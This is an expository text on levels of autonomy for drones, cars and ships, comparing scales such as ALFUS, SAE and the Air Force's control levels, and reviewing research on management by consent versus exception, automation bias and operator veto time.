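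In ALFUS, "level of autonomy" refers only to independence from humans, and the other axes provide context. The framework suggests five reference levels, according to who controls more of the work: remote control or teleoperation, human lead, shared, vehicle lead, and fully autonomous. "Shared" could cover a range of 45 to 55 per cent rather than an exact half. A washing machine would rank high on this scale, but that would mean little because its scores for mission and environment would be low. In the 2007 version, several measures still had no scale, and the group had not settled whether a fully autonomous robot has the same level of autonomy as an ant.

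### The Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels

The US Air Force Research Laboratory had already produced a scale for aircraft, the Autonomous Control Levels, which Bruce Clough described in 2002. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question*, the laboratory's team reasoned that if machines replace humans, the measure should come from research on human effectiveness, so it chose the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Huang traces this loop to Colonel John Boyd, who conceived it in the 1970s as a strategy for fighter pilots. Its steps closely match the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues had described, but the Air Force used them to rate the aircraft's ability, not to divide work between an aircraft and a person.

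The Pentagon's *UAS Roadmap 2005* (2005) contains a ten-level version that the directors of the armed services' research laboratories had adopted:

| Level | Ability |
|---|---|
| 1 | Flies under remote guidance |
| 2 | Diagnoses its own health in real time |
| 3 | Adapts to failures and flight conditions |
| 4 | Replans its route on board |
| 5 | Coordinates with a group |
| 6 | Replans tactics with the group |
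| 7 | Pursues tactical goals as a group |
| 8 | Shares control across the group |
| 9 | Pursues strategic goals as a group |
| 10 | Operates as a fully autonomous swarm |

From level 5 upward, every ability belongs to a group, so a lone aircraft cannot rank above level 4 however well it flies. The roadmap credits the Condor, an experimental UAV, with "fully autonomous flight" from takeoff to landing by 1989, but on its own scale only a swarm is fully autonomous. The levels also don't specify who authorizes actions, so a group of aircraft could coordinate perfectly and still need an operator's approval before every move.

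The roadmap used the scale to chart a rise in autonomy from 1955 to 2025, plotting existing aircraft, such as the Pioneer, the Predator and the Global Hawk, along with goals for aircraft still under development. The Pentagon expected computing power to drive this rise. It predicted that microprocessors would match the human brain in speed around 2015, and cited estimates that a personal computer would match human memory closer to 2030. It also admitted that nobody knew how many lines of code would amount to "thinking". A faster processor can help an aircraft replan its route sooner, but someone still has to write the software that coordinates it with others, so the hardware forecast gave little indication of when aircraft would reach the upper levels.

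### Cars, ships and aviation rules

The best-known levels of autonomy outside aviation are those for cars, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). At level 0 the driver does everything, perhaps with warnings from the car. At level 1 the car helps with one thing at a time, such as keeping in its lane. At level 2 it can steer, accelerate and brake in limited situations, but the driver must stay fully alert. At level 3 the driver can stop watching but must be ready to take over within a specified time. At level 4 the car needs no attention from the driver under nearly all conditions, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere. The levels grade how much human attention the car needs and under which conditions, but not how hard the journey is or whether the car can work with other cars.

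The National Academies report that the shipping industry does not consider the car levels directly transferable to vessels, because conditions at sea are so different. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, instead uses four degrees of autonomy. The first is a crewed ship with some automated processes, and the fourth is a fully autonomous ship. The second and third are both remotely controlled ships and differ only in whether there are seafarers on board. A ship can move between degrees during a voyage. A British industry code adds six levels of control, which may differ between functions aboard the same ship.

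Delegation means different things on these scales. At the British "delegated" level, the vessel announces what it intends to do and acts unless the operator objects in time. At the Bureau Veritas "human delegated" degree, the human must confirm first. In Billings' "management by delegation", the operator gives specific instructions and the machine follows them. A shipping company that ordered a "delegated" system without naming the scale could get a vessel that needs approval before it acts or one that acts unless the operator objects.

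Aircraft still had no agreed scale of autonomy in 2024. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), nearly all from the drone company Exyn Technologies, proposed adapting the SAE levels. They conceded that they were adding to the many definitions proposed since about 2002, and asked the industry to agree on theirs. Exyn sells autonomous drones, so it has an interest in which scale the industry adopts, although that does not make its proposal a bad one.

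The European Union's drone regulation of 2019 classifies flights by risk rather than by autonomy, using three categories: "open", "specific" and "certified". A heavy drone flown by hand over a crowd therefore faces stricter rules than a small one following a programmed route over an empty field. The regulation also defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. ICAO's definition requires only that the pilot does not intervene, so a flight that the pilot monitors and could stop can be autonomous under ICAO's definition but not under the European one.

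### Automation and autonomy

That disagreement is part of a wider one about where automation ends and autonomy begins. The US Defense Science Board, as summarised by the National Academies, distinguishes the two by their software. An automated system follows rigid rules and leaves everything else to an operator, while an autonomous system works out several courses of action and selects one to achieve its assigned objective.

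In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, Antsaklis defines autonomy by a system's ability to achieve goals under uncertainty, regardless of how its software works. By this definition, a simple controller that keeps a vehicle on course through a storm would be more autonomous than an elaborate planner that fails in light rain.

An article on eVTOL News instead defines autonomy by supervision. A task is not autonomous if a user is watching it and is able and willing to step in, however complex the task is and even if the user never steps in. It is autonomous if the user can watch but not act. Unmanned systems on Mars have to be autonomous in this sense because nobody on Earth can supervise them in real time.

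These definitions can classify the same vehicle very differently. The Defense Science Board would call the Kettering Bug automated because it followed fixed rules, but by the supervision test it was autonomous because nobody could intervene after launch. The YFQ-44A, the unmanned combat jet, would probably be autonomous by the Board's definition but not by the supervision test, because its software worked out its own manoeuvres while an F-22 pilot supervised it. By Antsaklis's definition, the jet is far more autonomous than the Bug because it can achieve its goals despite much more uncertainty.

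In *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, Hussein and Abbass (2018) use "automation" for what a group of robots can do and "autonomy" for how much freedom it has to do it. If people give the robots more freedom than their capability justifies, they rely on the robots too much and performance drops. Too little freedom wastes some of that capability. The distinction is useful to a designer because capability is hard to change, while changing the robots' freedom may only require a different setting.

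The US National Research Council describes "increasingly autonomous" systems as a spectrum, from autopilots and remotely piloted aircraft to highly sophisticated systems, instead of setting a threshold for autonomy (quoted in Ballin, 2016, *ARMD Strategic Thrust 6*, a NASA presentation). War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* suggests that definitions clash because people use "autonomy" for three things that can vary independently: the command relationship between human and machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision being automated. The supervision test concerns the command relationship, whereas the Defense Science Board's definition concerns the machine's complexity.

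### One inspection drone on every scale

Suppose a company inspects wind turbines with a quadcopter. The operator parks nearby, chooses a turbine, stops its rotor and presses "start". The drone computes a route around the three blades, uses a laser to keep its distance and takes photographs. Onboard software marks possible cracks. For each one, the drone proposes a closer look and, if the operator approves, adds the detour to its route. If the battery runs low, it flies home without waiting for approval and notifies the operator. It cannot detect other aircraft, so the operator has to watch for helicopters and can order it to land at any time. The flight takes 20 minutes. The drone typically finds six possible cracks, and the operator spends 20 seconds on each, or two minutes in all.

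| Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank: choosing the turbine | 1 of 10 | The operator chooses without help |
| Sheridan and Verplank: taking a closer look | 5 of 10 | The drone waits for approval |
| Sheridan and Verplank: returning on a low battery | 7 of 10 | The drone acts, then reports |
| Four stages, for finding cracks | High, fairly high, medium, high | The drone photographs and flies by itself, but an engineer checks the marks and the operator approves each detour |
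| ALFUS operating mode | Semi-autonomous | The drone works alone between approvals |
| ALFUS axes | High independence, moderate environment, simple mission | The operator approves detours for 10 per cent of the flight; blades are close and winds gusty; one drone does one job |
| Autonomous Control Levels | 4 of 10 | The drone replans its route but has no group |
| SAE levels, applied to flying | 2 of 5 | The operator must stay alert throughout |

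The 10 per cent in the table counts only the time spent on approvals. Watching for helicopters takes up the other 18 minutes, and if that counts as intervention, the drone's independence is close to zero. ALFUS provides the measure, but users decide what counts as intervention, so two careful people could place this drone at opposite ends of the same axis.

A small change to a system can alter its rating on one scale but not on another. If the company lets the drone take closer looks without asking, that decision rises from level 5 to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The drone stays at level 4 on the Autonomous Control Levels, because it has gained no new ability, and at SAE level 2, because somebody still has to look out for helicopters. If the company instead adds a sensor that detects helicopters and software that reliably avoids them, the drone could go from SAE level 2 to level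 4. The decision to take a closer look would stay at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the operator still approves each one. If two such drones divide the blades between them, they reach level 5 of the Autonomous Control Levels, even if the operator has twice as many requests to answer.

The drone is arguably autonomous under the Defense Science Board's definition, because it works out its own route. It is not autonomous under the supervision test or European law, because the operator can order it to land. Hussein and Abbass would note that the drone can already take a closer look by itself, and that the company has chosen not to let it.

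A buyer who asks only for a "level 4" inspection drone could get one that recommends a detour and leaves the flying to the operator, one that replans its own route, or one that nobody has to watch.

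## Whether autonomy comes in levels

If the buyer names the scale, the supplier at least knows what "level 4" means. Whether a level is a good basis for designing a vehicle is another matter. A designer who uses a scale this way takes four things for granted:

1. The vehicle has one level.
2. The levels have an order, so each is more autonomous than the one below it.
3. Moving up a level takes work away from people without creating new work for them.
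4. The level predicts how well the person and the machine will perform together.

Critics have attacked all four, with evidence of very uneven strength.

### One vehicle, many functions

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon the debate over levels of autonomy. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) reports that the retired senior officers, technologists and academics on the task force unanimously considered the definitions irrelevant to the real problems. The task force thought people had misread Sheridan's ten levels as meaning that a whole vehicle operates at one level. A mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and the division of work between person and computer can differ for each function and change during the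 flight.

The UAV over the sea, which corrected for gusts at level 8 while waiting at level 5 for approval to divert, is an ordinary case of this. Hardly anyone would say that such an aircraft has one level, yet the Pentagon's 2005 roadmap plotted each aircraft as a single point on a line rising towards 2025. The Board worried that such charts would lead engineers to add functions to the computer in order to reach the next level by a certain year, and perhaps to neglect the displays that show an operator whether the vehicle is still pursuing the right priorities.

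*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) quotes a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines whose cockpit policies rigidly defined levels of automation. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the other automatic features separately, in many combinations. After some experience with the policies, several airlines likewise concluded that the hierarchy of levels did not exist, and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

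### Whether higher means more autonomous

An aircraft with the autopilot on and the automatic throttle off is not clearly more or less autonomous than one with the opposite settings. Bradshaw and colleagues trace the difficulty to the word "autonomy", which covers both self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Hussein and Abbass make much the same distinction between capability and freedom. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. A sizeable team of engineers managed them in detail. The Kettering Bug was the reverse, since it could do very little but nobody could redirect it after launch. Ranking the rovers and the Bug on a single scale would mean ignoring one of these two qualities.

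Even for a single decision, the ten levels are not in a consistent order. Levels 5 to 7 are ordered by the operator's authority over the diversion, which shrinks at each step. But an aircraft at level 7 must report to the operator after it diverts, while one at level 8 reports only when asked, so it ranks higher for doing less. The level 8 aircraft is also harder to work with. David Woods, one of Bradshaw's co-authors, calls such machines "strong silent automation" because they do not give people the signals they need to anticipate what the machine will do.

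A scale that runs from human to computer also implies that the person loses whatever control the computer gains. Shneiderman (2020) rejects this in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* and puts automation and human control on separate axes. An airbag is high in automation and low in human control, because there is no time for anyone to intervene. Playing the piano is the opposite, and a mousetrap is low in both. When a task is complex and poorly understood, Shneiderman wants designers to aim for both high automation and high human control. One example is the surgical robot, whose automation gives a person finer control. Similarly, a camera drone that holds its position in the wind lets a photographer concentrate on framing the picture.

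Too much automation or too much human control is dangerous. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The software relied on a single sensor, the manual did not describe it, and Boeing had not trained pilots to override it.

The argument works well for whole vehicles, where the computer can do one job so that the person can do another better, but less well for a single decision with a deadline. The UAV over the sea either waits for the operator's approval or turns without it. A better display would help the operator choose the right airfield, but it would not change what happens if the operator does not answer. So the trade-off that Shneiderman calls unnecessary is real for such a decision, and a level of autonomy can describe it.

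### Work that automation creates

*Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) lists as a myth the belief that automation reduces the need for staff. Monitoring the new automation is itself a job for operators. Bradshaw and colleagues call the underlying error the "substitution myth", the idea that a machine can take over one human activity and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The automation may demand attention at a bad moment, give the operator more to keep track of, or require new knowledge.

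Organisations also use up whatever time they save. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a "law of stretched systems", under which people exploit any improvement to work faster or do more. Suppose the turbine company fits its inspection drone with the sensor that detects helicopters, so the operator is busy for only two minutes of each 20-minute flight. A manager will notice and assign the operator four more drones. Approving closer looks for all five takes ten minutes out of every 20, and some requests will arrive while the operator is still dealing with another. The operator's day is no easier, even though each drone needs less work.

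*No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) describes an "autonomy paradox" at the Department of Defense, where investment in autonomy raised operating costs instead of lowering them. The Defense Science Board found that growth in the Predator's data led to a 30 per cent increase in analysts, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. Part of that increase went to more surveillance, so the rise in staff does not by itself show that the automation failed.

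The Board's report also suggested that letting the Predator take off and land by itself could reduce 30 per cent of its operating costs. Automation should save labour here, probably because takeoff and landing have a clear beginning and end and a separate crew did them, so automating them could remove a whole job. Automating part of a job that someone must still supervise saves much less. A level of autonomy is a poor guide to staffing because it does not distinguish between these two cases.

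### Nuclear operators and the lumberjack effect

The claim that a level predicts performance has the most experiments behind it and is also the most disputed. Its best-known form is the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. According to this hypothesis, more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but it also reduces operators' situation awareness, so they do worse when the automation fails. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments supported this pattern.

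Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students. In one of those four, with working air traffic controllers, the degree of automation made no difference on any of six measures of performance, workload and situation awareness. Another had military personnel route simulated UAVs, and even defenders of the lumberjack effect list it as a conflicting result.

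Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, went back to four studies of nuclear operations in realistic simulators. In one, from 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had rated six scenarios by their level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the ratings by calculation. They counted how often the automatic controllers, protections and programs were active, and for how long, and in some versions subtracted the work that people did by hand. The formulas gave results that differed from each other and from the experts' ratings, and one could justify almost any rating by choosing the right formula. This is strong evidence against assigning one level to a whole stretch of complex work, but weaker evidence against assigning a level to a single function, where there is less to add up.

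In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in only when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that took so much control, and the researchers expected them to lose track of the plant. Screening found 17 episodes in which this had probably happened, but after experts examined them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, as predicted, but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures, so the experiment was not a demanding test.

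The most important study is *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of software support. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The predicted effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear.

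Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment did not test how operators cope with failed automation. A valve in the plant failed, while the support software kept working. For a UAV, the equivalent would be to test how operators cope with a failed autopilot by stopping the engine and leaving the autopilot on. Good software might well help operators when the engine stops.

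Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were but not what their current values were. A surveyor can know that the battery matters without knowing that it is at 40 per cent. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed these ratings too easily.

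Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated part of this. They pointed out that the same awareness measure had detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment, and that similar methods in the same laboratory had detected expected effects before. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it does not answer the objection about the valve. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the evidence for complex work was ambiguous. A UAV designer can reasonably treat the lumberjack effect as a reason to test what happens when the automation fails. The nuclear experiments do not justify skipping that test, but they make it risky to assume that trained crews will behave like students who have just learned the task.

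### What the levels were for

David Kaber opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on these questions in 2018. He accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but wanted to repair the approach with more detailed levels. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) gives the SAE levels for cars as an example. Each level would come with a description of the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong.

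According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber defended the levels partly because they are handy and partly because researchers had nothing better to offer designers. They found this unconvincing given the field's 65 years of work on the idea, and argued that people may reject a theory that doesn't work before they have a new one. They also described a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where the chief software architect of a production group at Schlumberger asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful and nobody said they did.

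Sheridan defends the list in his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explaining that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never intended to guide design. Shneiderman quotes him as saying in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. By defending the list this way, Sheridan concedes most of what the Defense Science Board said about roadmaps.

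Other defenders of levels make stronger claims. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that the model of a trade-off between routine performance and failures can still be useful in design, if researchers simplify parts of it and extend others. According to Kaber's summary, the model has to account for the fact that people's responses can jump between levels instead of changing smoothly. Mica Endsley also keeps levels of autonomy, but as one design choice among several. In Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, the designer sets a level for each function, and the level can change during the work. Cummings, whose three control loops describe the work of operating a UAV, is more critical in the same issue. According to Kaber, Cummings considers levels useful for classifying systems but of no further use in design.

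### Coactive design

The main alternative, coactive design, comes from Matthew Johnson and colleagues. It starts from interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on or can help each other. Johnson and Vera compare it to playing a duet, where the notes may be the same as in a solo but each player also has to coordinate with the other.

Designers break a job into parts and ask who can do each part and who could assist. They then work out what the performer and the assistant need from each other. Johnson (2016) names three requirements: each must be able to see what the other is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and influence it (directability).

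Suppose a UAV has to lower a box of insulin by winch to a village that a flood has cut off. The analysis might look like this:

| Part of the task | Who can do it | Who can assist | What the operator must observe, predict and direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a spot | The operator; the aircraft may mistake flooded grass for firm ground | The aircraft, by ruling out spots near wires | See the rejected spots and the reasons; know how near to wires the aircraft will go; move the chosen spot |
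| Hover in gusts | The aircraft | The operator, by picking a sheltered spot | See the wind and battery; know how long the aircraft can stay; send it elsewhere |
| Keep people clear | The operator, by watching the picture | The aircraft, by marking movement below | See the ground under the box; know when lowering will start; pause the winch |
| Release the box | The aircraft | The operator, by confirming that the box is down | See the tension on the line; know when the hook will open; delay the release |

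The aircraft also needs information about the operator. If its winch lowers a box 30 metres at one metre per second, a child running at four metres per second can arrive from 120 metres away before the box touches the ground. The operator's "all clear" at the start is not enough, so the aircraft has to detect whether the operator is still watching and have a programmed response if the picture link drops.

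Johnson and Vera distinguish required interdependence from opportunistic interdependence, where help is useful but the work can go on without it. The aircraft requires the operator's help to judge whether people are clear, so it should stop the winch when the link fails. The software that marks movement is useful but not required, so if only that fails, the operator can carry on and watch more carefully. A designer who asked only whether lowering should be at level 5 or level 6 would settle who starts the winch, but might leave out the pause button.

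Engineers have applied the method to real aircraft projects. Johnson reports validating it with UAVs. Drake et al. used it to study a US Marine Corps mission in which a crewed aircraft launches a UAV to help find and strike targets, and derived requirements and a conceptual design. This shows that the method can produce a specification, but not that the resulting aircraft would outperform one designed another way. The method takes effort, because every new part of the mission adds a row, and every new vehicle or crew member adds questions to every row.

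Shneiderman rejects the idea behind the name, insisting that computers are not teammates or "co-active partners" and should simply support people. This makes little difference for the winch, which needs a pause button whether or not the aircraft is called a partner. The metaphor could matter more after an accident, if it led people to treat the aircraft as sharing the blame. But Bradshaw and colleagues, including Johnson, also hold that only people can be responsible for the consequences.

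### Where a level is still useful

Johnson and Vera kept levels of automation in their framework as one of several ways to describe how a team divides its work. A level is useful there as long as it refers to a stated function. An engineer who reads "diverts at level 6" and has the scale at hand knows that the aircraft will divert unless somebody stops it. An experimenter can also compare two versions of an aircraft that differ only in the level of that function, and attribute a difference in the results to it. If the displays also differ, the experimenter can no longer isolate the effect of the level.

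Levels are less useful as labels for a whole product, even where an industry agrees on them. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the SAE levels leave out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both act on the car's motion. Two cars with the same level can therefore differ in whether they brake automatically in an emergency.

A buyer of the UAV that flies over the sea would do better to specify what the aircraft must do than to specify only a level of autonomy. When its fuel falls to a stated reserve, the aircraft must propose an airfield, show why it rejected the others, and turn towards the proposed airfield after thirty seconds unless the operator refuses. The operator must be able to choose another airfield for as long as the fuel allows. "Level 6" is a convenient abbreviation for the thirty-second period for refusal, but the buyer still has to specify the other requirements.

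## Acting with consent and acting unless vetoed

The thirty-second period for refusal distinguishes management by exception (level 6), where the vehicle acts unless the operator vetoes the action, from management by consent (level 5), where it waits for approval. Operators don't always answer, but when they answer every message promptly, the two levels give much the same result.

### What silence means

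Operators sometimes miss a message because they are watching another aircraft or talking to a colleague, or because the link has dropped. The software then gets no reply, so it can't distinguish these operators from one who has read the message and agrees with the plan. Without a reply, software that needs consent doesn't carry out the plan, while software that acts unless vetoed does.

| What the operator does | Under consent | Under exception |
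|---|---|---|
| Approves | The vehicle acts | The vehicle acts |
| Refuses in time | It does not act | It does not act |
| Misses the message | It does not act | It acts |
| Loses the link before answering | It does not act | It acts, unless its designers gave it another rule |
| Refuses after the time limit | It has not acted | It has already acted |

Neither default suits every action. The better one depends on whether wrongly waiting or wrongly acting would do more harm. Suppose a UAV delivering insulin to a flooded village runs low on battery and requests permission to fly home. If it waits for consent and the operator has missed the message, it ends up in the water. But if it lowers the box of insulin whenever the operator doesn't respond, it may lower it onto somebody. The UAV could sensibly fly home unless vetoed and use the winch only with approval.

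Mixing acting with consent and acting unless vetoed on one aircraft may confuse operators, though. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe experiments in which participants assigned new tasks to several simulated UAVs and then rerouted the aircraft. Participants did better when the two jobs were automated to a similar degree than when one was much more automated than the other. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to participants acting on a false belief about how the automation was set. The experiments varied how many steps people did by hand and did not compare consent with veto. Still, an operator could make the same mistake by forgetting whether the automation will wait or act if they don't respond.

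The name "management by exception" causes some confusion because it originally had nothing to do with vetoes. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, quote the engineer Frederick Taylor, who recommended in 1911 that managers read only short summaries in which an assistant had pointed out the unusually good and bad results. Some civil drone levels keep this older sense. In EU Drone Port's *JARUS methodology*, which describes levels from an international group of aviation authorities, a drone at the "manage by exception" level works alone and alerts a human only when a problem arises. The human can't veto routine actions because the drone doesn't announce them. This arrangement is closer to level 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale than to level 6.

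### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers usually describe the choice with the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop". The loop here is a single decision, such as whether to fire, not one of the three control loops. A person in the loop has to act before the machine can, as under consent. Under management by exception the operator is on the loop, which means watching a machine that can act by itself and being able to stop it.

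But an operator can also be on the loop without getting any warning. A ship's gun might fire as soon as its radar detects an incoming missile. A sailor with a switch to stop further firing is on the loop, but gets no warning before the first burst and so cannot veto it. Under management by exception, the sailor would see the target and a countdown before the gun fired. A navy that orders a gun with "a human on the loop" still has to specify how much warning that human will get.

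### Ruff's experiments with simulated aircraft

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) ran the best-known comparison of acting with consent and acting unless vetoed. According to McCarley and Wickens, in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, participants supervised one, two or four simulated UAVs on preprogrammed routes. They had to find four targets, three enemy and one friendly, while avoiding enemy fire and dealing with events as they came up. Some had no automated help, some had a decision aid that waited for their approval, and some had one that acted unless they vetoed it. The aid was either perfectly reliable or 95 per cent reliable.

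Ruff and colleagues measured efficiency as the number of enemy targets destroyed divided by the number of missiles fired. Consent gave the highest efficiency, while exception did no better than having no aid. Participants under consent were also more likely to catch the imperfect aid's false alarms, and they rated their situation awareness higher. Situation awareness was especially low under exception with the imperfect aid. However, when the aid was imperfect, participants rated the workload higher under consent than under exception. Situation awareness and trust in the automation fell as the number of UAVs grew.

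The efficiency measure favours caution. An operator who destroys all three enemy targets with three missiles scores 1, and one who needs a fourth missile scores 0.75. But an operator who destroys one target with one missile and never finds the other two also scores 1. The measure also excludes time, so it doesn't reflect the main drawback of consent, which is waiting for a busy person to answer.

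In 2004 Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues ran another experiment, with two or four UAVs and more tasks. Participants had to respond to unidentified aircraft, approve new routes, process images of possible targets and watch a status indicator. In some conditions the aids for images and routes were 75 per cent reliable, much less than before. Under management by exception, the software acted on an image after 40 seconds and on a route after 15 seconds unless the participant vetoed it.

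This time Ruff and colleagues found no consistent difference between consent and exception, possibly because the time limits were too long. Participants often carried out the recommendation themselves before the software did, especially when they had only two aircraft. An operator who always answers before the deadline is in effect working under consent.

A second experiment therefore used shorter limits. All participants had four UAVs, with either 15 or 40 seconds for an image and either 10 or 15 seconds for a route. Under exception, the shorter limits raised the workload ratings and worsened performance on both tasks. The software also acted before participants more often. Participants finished faster than in any other condition, which suggests they felt rushed. Under consent, the ratings hardly changed with the time limit.

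Later summaries make the two studies look more alike than they were. Cummings and colleagues, in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, cite both as showing that consent is superior. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, reports that exception brought higher workload and poorer performance in the 2004 study. According to McCarley and Wickens, the second experiment found this pattern for exception with short time limits, but the first experiment did not.

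Reynolds then compared consent and exception in another UAV simulator, with pilots, air traffic controllers and people trained in human factors. There were no significant differences in performance, workload or situation awareness. This doesn't prove that the two are equivalent, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. Cummings and colleagues cite an experiment of their own in which exception helped people schedule tasks for several UAVs. The case that consent is generally better rests mainly on the 2002 study. Designers can make more use of the finding that a short veto period harms performance, because they can lengthen the period.

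### Approving without noticing a conflict

Consent is supposed to make a person think before the machine acts. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether it does. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction combined goals that the aircraft could not meet together, or the instruction was sound but the aircraft's automated systems would carry it out inappropriately.

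The pilots often failed to detect the conflict and so did not stop the proposed action. Time pressure made this worse. They were particularly poor at detecting conflicts in how the automation would carry out an instruction, and missed these most often when the automation did more than they expected. For example, a pilot who approves a descent and expects only the height to change may not check the speed.

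Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. An earlier dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), reports that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, as did pilots with low trust in the automation. The second result is harder to explain, because distrustful pilots should have done better if too much trust in the automation were the whole problem. Distrust may not help pilots who cannot clearly tell what the automation is about to do.

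An operator can press the approval button without knowing everything the vehicle will do. A UAV may display "Divert to the northern airfield?" when its plan also includes climbing, slowing down and abandoning a photograph on the way. If the screen shows only the airfield, the operator approves the other three changes without seeing them. The message should list everything that will change and make the unexpected items easiest to see.

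Reynolds cites earlier work by Olson and Sarter in which airline pilots preferred consent because it gave them more control. Their preference shifted to exception when they had a high workload, complex tasks or little time. Exception saves busy pilots from approving every step, but they are also the most likely to miss the chance to veto one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. In a study by Manzey and colleagues that Chen and colleagues review, an automated aid helped people find faults in a simulated system while they handled other tasks. The aid improved their performance overall, but about half of them followed it when it gave a wrong diagnosis.

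This can happen because accepting everything usually works. Suppose an aid is right 95 times out of 100, and checking a recommendation takes ten seconds. An operator who checks all 100 spends nearly 17 minutes to find five errors, or more than three minutes for each. An operator who approves everything saves that time and is still right 95 times. Approving everything is reasonable if the errors are badly framed photographs, but not if they are attacks on the wrong people.

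Cummings and colleagues describe Dunlap and colleagues' simulation of management by consent, in which armed UAVs proposed plans for the operator to accept, reject or replace. The operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and at the higher levels of automation they killed more objects that were not targets. Requiring approval had therefore not prevented a bias towards accepting the proposals.

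Cummings and colleagues nevertheless expect automation bias to be more likely under exception, which is plausible because the operator can accept a recommendation by doing nothing. They consider exception effective for urgent, well-understood actions, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor that is close to a dangerous state, but potentially dangerous in military command, where the situation is much less certain.

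### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues, who cite an Army report, write that the system was operating under management by exception and gave operators about 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution. The displays were confusing and often incorrect, and the operators admitted they lacked training in such a complex system.

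Cummings and colleagues treat the shootdowns as cases of automation bias. They cite laboratory evidence that people tend to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system is unreliable, and they are not surprised that operators did the same under the stress of combat.

The confusing displays suggest another explanation. An operator who lets the computer fire after seeing a screen that wrongly shows an incoming missile has checked the recommendation, but the check is useless because the screen repeats the computer's mistake. Telling operators to be more sceptical would not have helped much in that case. They needed a second source of information, such as a radio call to somebody who knew where friendly aircraft were flying.

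Accounts also disagree about how the crew came to fire on the Tornado. The British military inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery, and that the crew launched the Patriot missile in what they believed was self-defence. If so, the crew chose to launch rather than failing to veto an automatic launch, and requiring a human to approve every launch would not have saved the Tornado.

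### When a veto is real

A veto gives the operator control only if they can use it in time, which was not the case with the stop button of the multicopter heading for the power line. The available time runs from the announcement to the last moment at which a refusal still works. Within it, the operator must notice the message, understand it, decide and send the command.

Suppose a UAV announces a new route around a storm, and the operator knows that a rescue helicopter is working in that area. The operator is looking at another screen and takes four seconds to notice the message. Understanding the route takes six seconds, deciding takes three, and sending the veto takes one, for a total of 14 seconds. The table applies this example to the two time limits that Ruff and colleagues used for routes.

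| Situation | Time limit | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 15 seconds | 14 seconds | One second to spare |
| One message | 10 seconds | 14 seconds | Four seconds late |
| Two messages at once, the second from another UAV | 15 seconds | 14 seconds for the first, 24 for the second | The second veto is nine seconds late |

In the last row, the operator notices both messages together but can deal with only one at a time, so the second needs another ten seconds. The operator and the software are as good as before, but the operator loses the veto over the second aircraft because there are now two to supervise.

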